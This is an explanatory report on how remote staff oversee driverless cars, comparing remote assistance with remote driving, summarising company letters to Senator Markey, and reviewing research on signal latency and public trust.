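# Human oversight of driverless cars: what remote staff do, how well it works, and what it does for public trust

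## What it means for a person to oversee a driverless car

A driverless car is a car in which an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving within set places and conditions, so nobody aboard has to drive or be ready to take over. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox run such cars as taxis in the United States, and Aurora runs driverless trucks. Most operators employ people in distant offices who answer questions that the ADS sends and do not watch the car drive between questions. This differs from what many people picture, which is someone in a control tower watching every vehicle and stepping in when one errs.

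Waymo has too few remote staff on duty to assign one to watch each car. According to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and none of them had the job of continuously monitoring a car or set of cars.

The press still tends to describe remote staff as if they worked in a control tower. *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026), from the Norwegian engineering news site Tu.no, describes today's self-driving cars as really a kind of remote-controlled taxi, with "invisible" drivers in distant control rooms each minding many cars at a time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes "a small army of human overseers" who help the cars through complex scenarios. This is more accurate, though "overseer" suggests that these workers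 watch the road constantly, which most do not. The senator in that headline, Edward Markey, wrote to seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. His office later reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that these workers were largely unknown to the public and generally do not control steering, braking or acceleration.

### What the car has to do by itself

A person's role in a driverless car depends on how much of the driving the machine does. Engineers usually describe this with the six levels, 0 to 5, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, the main professional body for vehicle engineers. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout and correct the system at once when it goes wrong. In the words of SAE's summary chart, printed in Autonomous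 Vehicle Engineering (2021), "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". Robotaxi companies design for Level 4, where the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within certain limits, which can include a mapped district, a type of road, the time of day or the weather. Within those limits, the ADS also handles its own failures and is designed not to rely on a human to intervene.

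The manufacturer assigns a car's SAE level, which describes its design. SAE defines each role by what the person or system is supposed to do, whether or not they do it, so a Level 2 driver who has stopped looking at the road is still the driver, and a Level 4 car can drive badly. The safety engineer Phil Koopman adds in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that the levels show very little about how people are involved, since a Level 4 fleet still needs staff to respond to requests from the cars, deal with breakdowns and be on call.

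At Level 4, the ADS takes over the dynamic driving task, SAE International's term for everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to what appears in them, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task doesn't include deciding where to go or when to leave, so someone who sends a car to the airport isn't driving it, just as a taxi passenger isn't driving the taxi.

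The ADS must also be able to end a trip that cannot or should not continue. It does this by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. This can mean parking on the shoulder but also, in some circumstances, stopping in the lane, which is less safe than the name suggests. Much of the work of remote staff begins at about this point, when a car has stopped or is about to, and could continue if a person helped it interpret the scene.

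### Five human roles

People can have several roles with an automated car, and arguments about "human oversight" often shift from one role to another. The table distinguishes five of them.

| Role | Watches continuously? | Who starts the contact? | Can the person move the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, inside the car | Yes | The safety driver, on noticing trouble | Yes, with the car's own wheel and pedals |
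| Remote driver | Yes, for as long as the remote driving lasts | The ADS, by a request, or the remote driver | Yes, by steering, braking and accelerating over a data link |
| Remote monitor | Yes, one car or several | The monitor, on noticing trouble | It varies: some designs provide full controls, others only an emergency stop |
| Remote assistant | No, as a rule | Nearly always the ADS | Not directly: the ADS carries out the advice, delays it or refuses it |
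| Fleet dispatcher | No | The dispatcher | No: the dispatcher puts the car into service and the ADS drives it |

The staff in most real control rooms are remote assistants, whereas the person in the imagined tower is a remote monitor. The difference is who has to notice that something is wrong. According to Koopman, the job is supervision if the person is supposed to spot the problem, and deciding and approving if the automation is supposed to spot it and request help. SAE International similarly distinguishes monitoring from mere receptiveness, using the example that someone who hears a telephone ring has not necessarily been monitoring it.

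A remote assistant can therefore help only with problems that the ADS has recognised. The arrangement works well in SAE's example, where a car stops for a large object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the ADS to proceed. But if the ADS mistakes a real obstacle for an empty bag with full confidence, it sends no request, and nobody in the office has any reason to look. A remote monitor would at least have a chance of catching the error.

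Companies stress that the assistant's job has little to do with driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that Aurora's specialists can only inform or advise, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if and when it finds a safe way to do so. Aurora follows guidance from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC). AVSC (2023) defines remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle".

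Koopman thinks this understates the role. Telling a car whether a traffic light is red or green is a small part of the dynamic driving task. If the answer changes what the car does, the person who gave it has affected safety, and if no answer could change anything, there was no point in asking. Waymo's letter to Markey partly answers this by saying that the ADS sends requests even when it could confidently proceed, resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers, and can reject the advice it gets. But Koopman's argument still holds for the cases where a person's answer did change what the car did.

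*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by what the vehicle does with the human input, which is a sharper test than the equipment in the control room. The paper divides automated driving into sensing the scene, planning a path and acting through the steering, throttle and brakes. Input at the sensing or planning stage is remote assistance, because the ADS still turns it into motion. Input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is remote driving. By this test, a person using a steering wheel and pedals would still be assisting if the car treated a turn of the wheel as a suggestion to go around something and worked out its own movements.

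Shi and colleagues say the assistant should wait unless they happen to notice a defect, in which case they may act first, for instance by taking the car out of service. They also want the assistant to keep watching when the advice leads the car somewhere its own software would not have gone, because the ADS may then be disregarding an object it had detected and can no longer reliably avoid a collision by itself.

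Not everyone treats remote monitoring as a separate role. SAE lists no such role, and Shi and colleagues fold monitoring into assisting and driving, reasoning that a watcher needs to know what to watch for. The British standards body, BSI (2023), in its vocabulary of automated driving, counts watching the road from afar "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving, even if the watcher never touches a control. That makes sense, because a person who must be ready to brake carries much of a driver's burden.

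A job title does not determine a worker's role, and one worker may have several roles. Tesla's staff are mostly remote assistants. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, they watch a queue of help requests, and software assigns them to a car. As a last resort, they may take direct control at up to 10 miles per hour, which makes them remote drivers during that time. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. When Waymo wrote to Markey, it had never used the tool outside training. Zoox wrote that its team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but also that its "tacticians" are not in the loop until the ADS sends a request, so "monitors" cannot have the same meaning there as in the table. Nuro wrote that its remote assistants "supervise" vehicles, but it limits them to structured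 input that the car can override.

### How far the control-tower comparison holds

An air traffic controller is responsible for the aircraft in a block of airspace or on an airfield. The controller follows all of them continuously, by radar, radio or sight, and tells pilots to climb, turn, slow down or wait so that they stay a set distance apart. Airliners under radar between airports are typically kept five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The pilots fly the aircraft, and a captain may depart from an instruction in an emergency.

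Urgent Communications' *Will driverless cars need remote human supervision?* reports that Benedikt Kloss of the consultancy McKinsey thinks one remote driver might supervise one to five vehicles at first and 20 to 30 later, as an air traffic controller looks after the jets in a stretch of airspace. Kloss left open whether that person would steer the car or only tell it whether it is safe to go on.

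In 2019, Åsa Tamsons of the telecoms manufacturer Ericsson suggested an operations centre for automated trucks, where staff would receive alerts about which trucks needed help. *Self-Driving Trucks Will Always Need People*, a column in IEEE Spectrum, described this as a cross between a control tower and a telecoms network centre. The use of alerts makes it closer to a telecoms network centre.

The comparison is partly apt. In both cases, one person deals with many vehicles and gives instructions about where to go and when, while somebody or something else handles the controls. The comparison also explains how a remote worker can matter without steering.

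Unlike a remote assistant, who is expected to look at a car only when it sends a request, an air traffic controller must watch aircraft even when no pilot is calling. Controllers keep aircraft away from each other, and nearly everything in busy airspace is under their instruction. No one in a robotaxi office keeps a car apart from the cyclists, children and human drivers around it, none of whom take instructions from the office. The car's automated driving system (ADS) does that, second by second. A pilot must normally obey a controller, while an ADS treats a remote assistant's input as advice. An airliner that loses its radio still has two trained people in the cockpit. A driverless car that loses its data link can stop, which an airliner in flight cannot do, but it has only its software to rely on.

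Remote staff are also compared to dispatchers, but the word covers several jobs. Interiano likened Aurora's staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejected a comparison to aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. SAE uses the term for someone who switches on the ADS and puts the car into service, but does not have to advise it.

### Trust, and what there is to trust

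False beliefs about who is watching a driverless car matter because people act on them. Research on this usually starts with *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review by John Lee and Katrina See. It defines trust as an attitude, the belief that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, such as getting into the car. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well it does what people count on it to do. A software update can change a car's trustworthiness overnight without changing anyone's trust in it.

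Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. *Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, defines misuse as relying too heavily on automation and disuse as neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See link misuse to trust that exceeds the system's abilities and disuse to trust that falls short of them. A pedestrian who steps in front of a robotaxi believing that someone in an office will brake for her trusts too much, while a traveller who refuses to board one trusts too little if it is safer than the taxi he takes instead.

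Lee and See note that people can trust a whole system or one part of it, and that they often fail to tell the parts apart. A passenger of a driverless car who says "I trust the car" could mean the ADS, the remote staff or the company's name.

There are three separate questions: whether the car is safe, whether the overseer makes it safer, and whether people believe either of these things. Evidence on one may not answer the others. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that, compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over their first 127 million driverless miles. That figure reflects the cars and remote staff working together, so it cannot show how much the staff contributed. Measuring their contribution would require knowing how often their answers changed what a car did, and with what result. Markey's office found that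 all seven companies declined to disclose even how often staff intervene. Public belief may not match either the crash record or the staff's actual contribution. A passenger may relax because she assumes somebody is watching the car, and the car may well be safe, but most operators do not employ anyone to watch it.

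## What happens when a driverless car asks for help

A request usually begins when the ADS detects something it cannot resolve by itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where an unusual pattern of cones makes it unclear which lane is closed. Motional's *Smart Choices* (2023) mentions other causes, such as a blocked sensor, or a road where the car can only proceed by crossing a lane divider, which Motional has programmed its robotaxis not to do. A car that stops at a lane divider may have interpreted the road correctly and need permission more than information.

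For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine experts to describe the whole process, from self-driving to human help and back, because they knew of no published account of it. The companies' own descriptions fill in many of the steps.

### From the question to the answer

At Waymo the request is typically a question. A Motional car sends a description of the situation and its own plan. At Zoox, according to a New York Times passage that NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quotes, the worker gets a short message in a small coloured window at the side of the screen.

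Waymo's software then matches each request with an available agent who has passed the tests for that kind of request, according to the company's letter to Markey. Requests range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to working out a path around an obstacle.

The agent starts without knowing how the car got into its situation. In *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025), an experienced operator who tried a prototype described landing in the interface "from nowhere". Waymo's agents can watch the camera feeds live or rewind them, and can see a three-dimensional picture of what the ADS has detected around the car. Zoox's staff can see the car's planned next move. With the video and the software's version of the scene side by side, a person can notice where the two differ.

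Remote agents' answers vary in how specific they are. A Waymo agent may confirm that a lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. A Motional agent approves the car's plan or suggests another. For instance, if traffic blocks a pick-up area, the agent might suggest changing lanes twice in a row to get past instead of waiting for the traffic to clear.

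The ADS then checks the answer against current road conditions. Drawing a path takes an agent seconds, but Motional points out that a pedestrian may step off the kerb in that time. If so, the car does not move, and the agent and the software look for another solution. Waymo's letter describes a video in which a car delays following a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the assistant proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, also blocks expired commands, so a late answer has no effect.

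Companies cite these checks as their main reason for calling the human's input "advice". Markey's office doubts that the checks are reliable, pointing to a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

When the car moves on, the Waymo agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from any car in the fleet. Waymo says its agents give advice, on average, within "a matter of seconds" of a request. Motional aims to help so quickly that passengers may not notice, though it says a particularly tricky scene can delay a car for a minute.

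### While the car waits

Companies differ in what the car does while it waits for an answer. Motional's cars first make a safe manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, and are typically stationary or moving very slowly during the exchange. Waymo's automated driving system keeps driving while it works on the question.

Waymo's cars resolve most requests before an agent replies, so a raw count of requests would overstate how much work the agents do. Waymo says the rate of requests per mile has fallen "materially" but gives no figure. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. It did not publish the total number of interactions, so these shares show only that its cars got better at passing parked trucks and debris relative to everything else they needed help with.

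If nobody answers, the car has to handle the situation itself. Interiano wrote that Aurora's safety requirements cover a specialist failing to respond "for whatever reason", and that the truck would then make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Other companies describe similar fallbacks for a broken data link. Waymo's cars keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars stop in a safe position, moving to one first if necessary.

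Markey's office took this as a concession. It argued that a car that stops operating until its connection returns depends on timely human help, and that the fallback assumes the car can get off the road without that help. Motional says it stops a disconnected car out of caution and to keep track of its fleet. Both points have some merit, because a car that loses its link can still steer, brake and avoid a cyclist, but it can no longer get help at the next blocked lane. A car that loses its link after getting stuck is a harder case, since whatever blocked its route may also block its way to the kerb. Waymo tells riders that its cars will stop in the road if that is the safest course.

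When remote help doesn't work, somebody has to go to the car. Waymo sends roadside staff and says they will arrive within a few minutes and drive the passenger to the destination. This is harder with Zoox's robotaxi, which has no controls for a human driver. Zoox began charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

### How far remote staff can control the vehicle

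The seven companies that answered Markey in February and March 2026 all say the automated driving system (ADS) normally drives the vehicle. They differ in what staff can send to the vehicle and in whether anyone can move it more directly. The table compares their letters.

| Company | What remote staff can send | Most direct control | If the link fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Information and advice | None | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
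| May Mobility | Suggestions, and approval of choices the vehicle proposes | None | Not described |
| Motional | Approval of a plan, another path, or a direction to move or stop | None | The car moves to or keeps a safe position and stops |
| Nuro | Limited, structured input | None | The car comes to a "safe state" |
| Tesla | Advice, a changed path, short nudges forward or back, a new destination, door locks, system reboots | Direct driving at up to 10 mph | Not described |
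| Waymo | Answers, a choice of lane, a proposed path | A prompt to creep forward at 2 mph | The car finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | An assessment of the scene, a suggested path | None | The car can pull over by itself |

Tesla gives its remote staff the most control. They can drive a car directly, but can start only when it is moving at 2 mph or less and the ADS grants them access. According to another passage in Tesla's letter, the car must be stationary before they start. The software also checks the connection quality and the car's condition before accepting any command. Tesla has this feature so that staff can move a badly placed car immediately instead of waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to arrive.

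Waymo built its 2 mph tool for a narrower version of the same problem, a car stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder. Only agents in the United States may use it. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, but it comes close under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, because the prompt sets a speed and a steering angle and leaves the ADS little to plan.

Waymo has had less need for the tool since November 2026. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways that month, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that the fleet returned mainly to local roads and minor state highways. In one of the incidents behind the ban, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo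 also recalled its cars to change how their software handles closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic.

Aurora also operates on freeways but has no equivalent tool. Interiano presents this as a security benefit because neither Aurora's staff nor an intruder can take over the steering, brakes or accelerator. But a stranded truck must move itself or wait for someone to reach it.

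Motional's limits need qualifying because, as Markey's office noted, its cars typically still ran with a person in the vehicle supervising them, a safeguard that driverless cars lack.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, seems to have expected closer monitoring from Zoox than the company described to Markey. In a letter to Zoox about its permission to operate, NHTSA repeated the company's assurance that remote staff "will monitor the operation to ensure passenger and vehicle safety". That assurance is consistent with staff waiting for a car's request if monitoring means tracking where the cars are and which ones have stopped, but not if it means watching the road for hazards.

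Remote staff can affect where a car goes even though they cannot steer it. May Mobility's assistants approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Waymo's 2024 post shows an agent helping a car make room for a truck on a blocked, narrow street by using a private driveway, which its cars ordinarily avoid. In cases like these, the software can already carry out the manoeuvre, and the person decides that an exception is justified. Motional sets a tighter limit and says its cars refuse suggestions to mount a kerb or cut across a parking lot.

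Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, concludes that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are safe together. "Driver" overstates the role of an assistant who confirms which lane the cones close, but Koopman's point about safety doesn't depend on the word. An assistant who approves an exception removes one of the car's usual safeguards, and the automated driving system then has to catch any danger the assistant missed.

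### After a crash, and with riders aboard

Remote staff sometimes start work on an incident after something has already gone wrong. At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed the street quickly, passing between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked, hit her and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

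A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, then called 911. The agent later instructed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

The NTSB does not mention any remote involvement before the impact, and Waymo told Markey that requests are not meant to help with real-time collision avoidance. Waymo also wrote that its cars are meant to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without an agent's confirmation. But in Santa Monica the car stopped in its lane and reached the kerb later, with an agent's directions. That may have been better, since a car that moves by itself after hitting a child could hurt her again.

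Waymo gives this work to its Event Response Team, whose members are all in the United States. They deal with the police and the rider, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require. Waymo says they also coordinate with emergency services.

These duties can be more urgent than answering a question about cones. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) argued that a shooting in Austin exposed the limits of remote supervision when vehicles or the public need immediate help. An ambulance crew facing a stationary robotaxi has no driver to signal, so unless the car has already requested help, the crew has to find a way to reach someone who can help move it.

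Companies differ in how their remote staff communicate with riders. Tesla's remote staff can talk with passengers who ask for help. Waymo has a separate support team that riders can call from the car or the app, and after a collision the team contacts them through the car's speakers or by phone. Motional's remote assistants cannot see or hear inside the cabin.

Since August 2026, riders in some Waymo cars have also been able to ask Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to have the car pull over. Gangwar (2026), in *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*, notes that Gemini cannot control the car's movement or route and cannot access live driving data.

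A passenger who doesn't respond is a harder problem. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who was riding home late at night from a birthday party in Los Angeles. He remembers soft music, then firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right. A taxi driver could have shaken him awake. Remote staff can speak through the car's speakers, but if the rider doesn't answer, a deep sleeper looks much like someone who has lost consciousness. Calling 911 is reasonable given that doubt, though it takes up a fire crew's time when the rider is only asleep.

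### Commands compared with a steering wheel

Most of these companies have chosen to send the car advice instead of driving it remotely. The argument for this is that a remote driver can't feel the car accelerate or tilt, has trouble judging speed and distance on a screen, and sees delayed pictures. Experiments give some support to command-based control, but they provide more evidence about which kind of command works best than about how commands compare with remote driving.

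Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested three ways of guiding simulated cars through roadworks on a fast road. With path planning, the participant picked one of up to three paths the software offered. With waypoint guidance, the participant clicked a series of points for the car to follow. With trajectory guidance, the participant drew the route by dragging the mouse. In all three, the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions itself.

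The 23 participants were aged 18 to 28 and had no experience of remote control. Each used every method with one, two, three and four cars asking for help at once, which came to 30 requests per person. They had 120 seconds to deal with all the cars in each round.

Participants rated picking a path the most usable method, at 82 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, against 65 for waypoints and 58 for drawing. They also found it the least demanding, with an average workload of 6.1 on a 20-point scale, compared with 8.0 for waypoints and 9.7 for drawing. They missed the most requests when they had to draw, and the gap widened sharply when four cars needed help at the same time.

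Part of this advantage came from the number of inputs each method required. At the standard zoom level, a participant could get a car through the roadworks by choosing three paths, but needed at least seven inputs with waypoints and ten with drawing. Choosing paths also assumes that the ADS can still work out usable paths and only lacks confidence in them or permission to take them. When the software has misread the scene, a good path may not be among the options, which is a reason to let staff draw a route as well, as Motional and Zoox do, even though drawing did worst in the test. The experiment did not include a remote-driving condition, so it cannot show whether any of the three methods works better than remote driving.

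An earlier study by Brecht and colleagues, which Colley and colleagues describe, did include direct control. Eight experts from the car and remote-operation industries assessed six methods and recommended combining three. In the first, a person chooses among paths that the software proposes. In the second, the person corrects what the software has perceived, for instance by marking an apparent obstacle as free space. In the third, called shared control, the person and the automation steer together. The experts did not recommend plain remote driving, though eight experts' opinions are weak evidence about safety.

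Tener and Lanir asked 14 people with a background in remote operation what they thought of commands such as "bypass from left". Twelve had extensive experience of operating unmanned ground vehicles, and many of them had done so in the army, using a steering wheel and pedals. The other two had helped develop such systems. In video calls of about 90 minutes, the participants clicked through a 175-screen prototype to get a car past a police roadblock, into heavy traffic at a junction, and around an obstacle such as a fallen tree.

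All but one of the participants considered high-level commands a realistic and desirable way to guide a car. In their review, Wolf and Diermeyer describe the study's usability scores as good and its acceptance scores as relatively positive. But four of the supporters said it depended on the situation. One estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten and that the other three would need manual driving. Another felt less in control when using commands. The participant who disagreed thought commands could work only if every vehicle on the road were automated.

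The junction task showed that commands become awkward when an operator has to repeat them. To edge into traffic, an operator might press "progress slowly" again and again, and several participants wanted to know whether each press would make the car roll forward and stop or cover a fixed distance. One warned against trying "to drive in real-time with buttons". Tesla's short nudges forward and back raise the same difficulty. A single nudge is a simple instruction, but an operator who sends several in a row while watching for a gap is doing much of a driver's work with poorer controls.

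Tener and Lanir's participants clicked through still images and did not guide a moving car. Colley and colleagues used moving traffic but deliberately left out latency, so their participants saw the road without the delay that real remote staff always face.

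## What a remote person can see, and how late

Three delays come between a car's request for help and the answer taking effect. The first is latency, the time it takes for pictures to reach the office and for the reply to reach the car. The request may also have to wait for a free assistant, who then needs time to understand the scene and choose an answer. Companies have published figures mainly for latency, which is often the shortest of the three.

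Senator Markey asked how long it takes for a person to begin dealing with a car's request, and how long it then takes for the car to act on that person's input. In its letter to Markey, Waymo gave latency figures that exclude the time to assign, review and answer a request. It put the average for the whole exchange at "a matter of seconds". None of the seven companies said how long a car typically waits for a free assistant, which depends largely on staffing.

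### How long the signal takes

The table shows the one-way latencies, in milliseconds (ms), that the companies gave Markey's office in February and March 2026.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms from assistant to car | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Waymo | About 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for the Philippines | Not published |
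| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not published | Not published |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Motional's signals probably take longer in one direction because video contains far more data than a reply. Neumeier (2019), in *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, estimated that remote driving needs at least 3 megabits per second to send pictures from three low-resolution cameras, but only 0.25 to send steering commands to the car. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports that, for a one-tenth-scale car on a real wireless network, signals from the car also took longer than commands to it, at about 300 ms compared with 100 ms.

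Cameras, computers and screens also add delay. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) ran a driving simulator's video on a single workstation. Even before they added any network delay, a movement of the steering wheel took about 413 ms to show on the screen. This makes the companies' latency figures hard to compare. Waymo defines latency as the time needed to transmit "a piece of information", which doesn't make clear whether its figures include the time taken to compress and display video.

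Waymo and Markey's office disagree about whether it matters that half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo argues that distance matters much less than the route through the network, since its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office points out that latency is two-thirds higher overseas. Both observations fit the speed of light in optical fibre. A signal takes about 8 ms to travel 1,000 miles, which would barely affect a median latency of 150 ms, but at least 60 ms to travel the roughly 7,500 miles between Arizona and the Philippines.

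Latency can also rise well above its typical level. May Mobility's worst case is about four times its usual latency. In *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, Neumeier (2023) measured mobile networks while driving around Germany and concluded that they could support remote driving in principle, but varied too much to support it at all times.

### How far the car travels in the meantime

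A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 3.4 metres in 250 ms, which is less than its own length, and about 67 metres during a five-second wait for an answer. Five seconds is only an illustration, because Waymo has not said how many seconds it means by "a matter of seconds". At 10 mph, the fastest Tesla allows its remote staff to drive, a car covers 1.1 metres in 250 ms.

Waymo compares its latency to the blink of an eye, which lasts 100 to 400 ms. The durations are similar, but a remote driver's view is delayed the whole time, not just for a moment. The driver's commands also take time to reach the car. If each direction takes 250 ms, at least half a second passes between an event in front of the car and the car's first response to the remote driver. At 30 mph, the car travels 6.7 metres in that time, and the driver's reaction time adds to that distance.

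Delay also makes a car harder to steer remotely. If the car drifts left, the driver sees the drift late and steers right, but the correction also arrives late, after the car has drifted further. Seeing no response yet, the driver may steer harder. By the time the picture shows the car turning, it has turned too far and the driver has to steer back. An assistant who tells the car which lane is open doesn't have this problem, because the ADS does the steering.

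### Where the 300 ms figure comes from

Markey's office wrote that, according to research, a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It cited an experiment that Neumeier and colleagues published in 2019 and that Neumeier later described in his dissertation.

The 28 participants, all licensed drivers, used a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They wove between pylons, followed a winding road and parked, doing each task three times: with no added delay, with 300 ms added and with a longer delay. They also drove a longer route on which the delay varied. The simulator itself added 67 ms throughout.

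The effect of the delay depended on the task. Between the pylons, a 300 ms delay made participants turn the wheel further and drive more slowly, at 17.9 km/h instead of 20.1, but only the longer delay made them leave the lane significantly more often. On the winding road, they braked harder with 300 ms but otherwise drove about as well as without it. In the parking task, at around 4 km/h, neither delay made a significant difference. Participants found driving more demanding with each increase in delay.

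Neumeier measured lane position, steering, speed, braking and workload, but not crashes. He concluded that a delay below 300 ms should be acceptable for skilled, trained remote drivers, and described the results as "first tendencies". He had already listed 250 ms as the maximum and 300 ms as tolerable in slides from June 2019. His experiment supports 300 ms as a rough point at which demanding driving begins to suffer, but it does not show that driving becomes dangerous there.

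His 300 ms was also a round-trip figure, while the companies reported one-way figures. Motional's two figures add up to 380 ms. If signals take equally long in both directions, Nuro's round trip is about 400 ms, and Waymo's is about 300 ms for US centres and 500 ms for the Philippines. These delays would be worrying if the staff were steering at normal speeds. Tesla, the only one of the seven that lets its staff drive a car directly, did not publish its latency.

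### Other tests of remote driving

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found a threshold in a similar range for a small mobile robot. People steered the robot at six levels of delay, and both their speed and accuracy first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 ms. The agreement makes it less likely that Neumeier's result came from a quirk of his simulator, although a slow robot is a poor model of a car in traffic.

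Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested longer delays in more realistic situations. Their 25 participants, mostly recruited at a university, drove a simulated route with a rolling obstacle, roadworks, a faulty level crossing and pedestrians getting off a bus. The researchers added 100 or 300 ms of delay, bringing the total to roughly 500 to 700 ms, and varied the video quality.

With the longer delay, participants changed steering direction more often, as one would expect if they were overcorrecting. They also crashed 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the data are consistent with anything from a 30% reduction to a more than sevenfold increase. With good video and 300 ms of added delay, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the speed in the best condition, but the researchers could not show the same for heavily compressed video. Even the best condition had a delay of over 400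 ms, so the study cannot identify a safe level of delay.

*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) studied 14 trained remote drivers on public streets in Las Vegas. Participants in simulator studies, by contrast, usually have little or no practice in remote driving. The drivers in Las Vegas worked for Vay, a remote-driving company that also employed two of the authors. Between August 2023 and October 2024 they drove 24,221.5 kilometres, some of it with a safety driver in the car. They drove only in daylight and dry weather, on streets with a reliable connection and a speed limit of 35 mph or less.

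Harsh braking, acceleration and steering became less frequent over the drivers' first 600 kilometres or so. Their average speed, including stops, rose mainly over the first 300 kilometres and levelled off at 21 to 25 km/h from about 400 kilometres. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few drivers. Drivers who had learned the area road by road also braked less often and less hard than drivers trained on typical scenarios, but the first group had much more experience, which may explain part of the difference.

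The study shows that trained people can drive remotely in a city under conditions the company has chosen. It cannot show how safe this is compared with ordinary driving, because it excluded conventional drives and measured smoothness and pace instead of crash rates. The learning curve matters for robotaxi companies because staff who drive remotely only as a last resort, as at Tesla, may take a very long time to accumulate 600 kilometres of practice.

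Practice also does not solve the problem of sudden takeovers. Colley and colleagues, citing earlier work by Cummings and others, consider it unsafe to expect a remote person to take control of a fast-moving car within seconds. That leaves remote driving for cars that have already pulled over or are travelling below 10 mph, which is also Tesla's limit.

### Why advice can wait longer, and when it can't

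Zoox argues in its letter to Markey that latency is less critical for its service than for remote driving, because its staff do not have to respond in real time to prevent a collision. If the car is stopped while it waits for an answer, a slow response mainly delays the passenger, although a car stopped in a traffic lane also obstructs the traffic behind it.

This argument is weaker for a car that keeps moving while it waits for an answer, as Waymo's may do. If the answer takes five seconds, a car travelling at 30 mph could by then be 67 metres past the scene on the assistant's screen.

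The street around a stationary car keeps changing. In five seconds, a pedestrian can walk about seven metres, enough to get from the pavement to the middle of the road. Zoox says that if an assistant's information is out of date, the car will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This safeguard should work when the ADS can recognise the new danger itself, as with the cyclist in Waymo's video.

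It is less reassuring when the change involves something the ADS could not interpret. Suppose a car requests help because its software cannot determine whether a police officer is waving it through. The remote assistant sees the officer beckon and answers yes, but meanwhile the officer has raised a hand to stop traffic. The software could not interpret the first gesture, so it may not interpret the second either, and the path may look clear.

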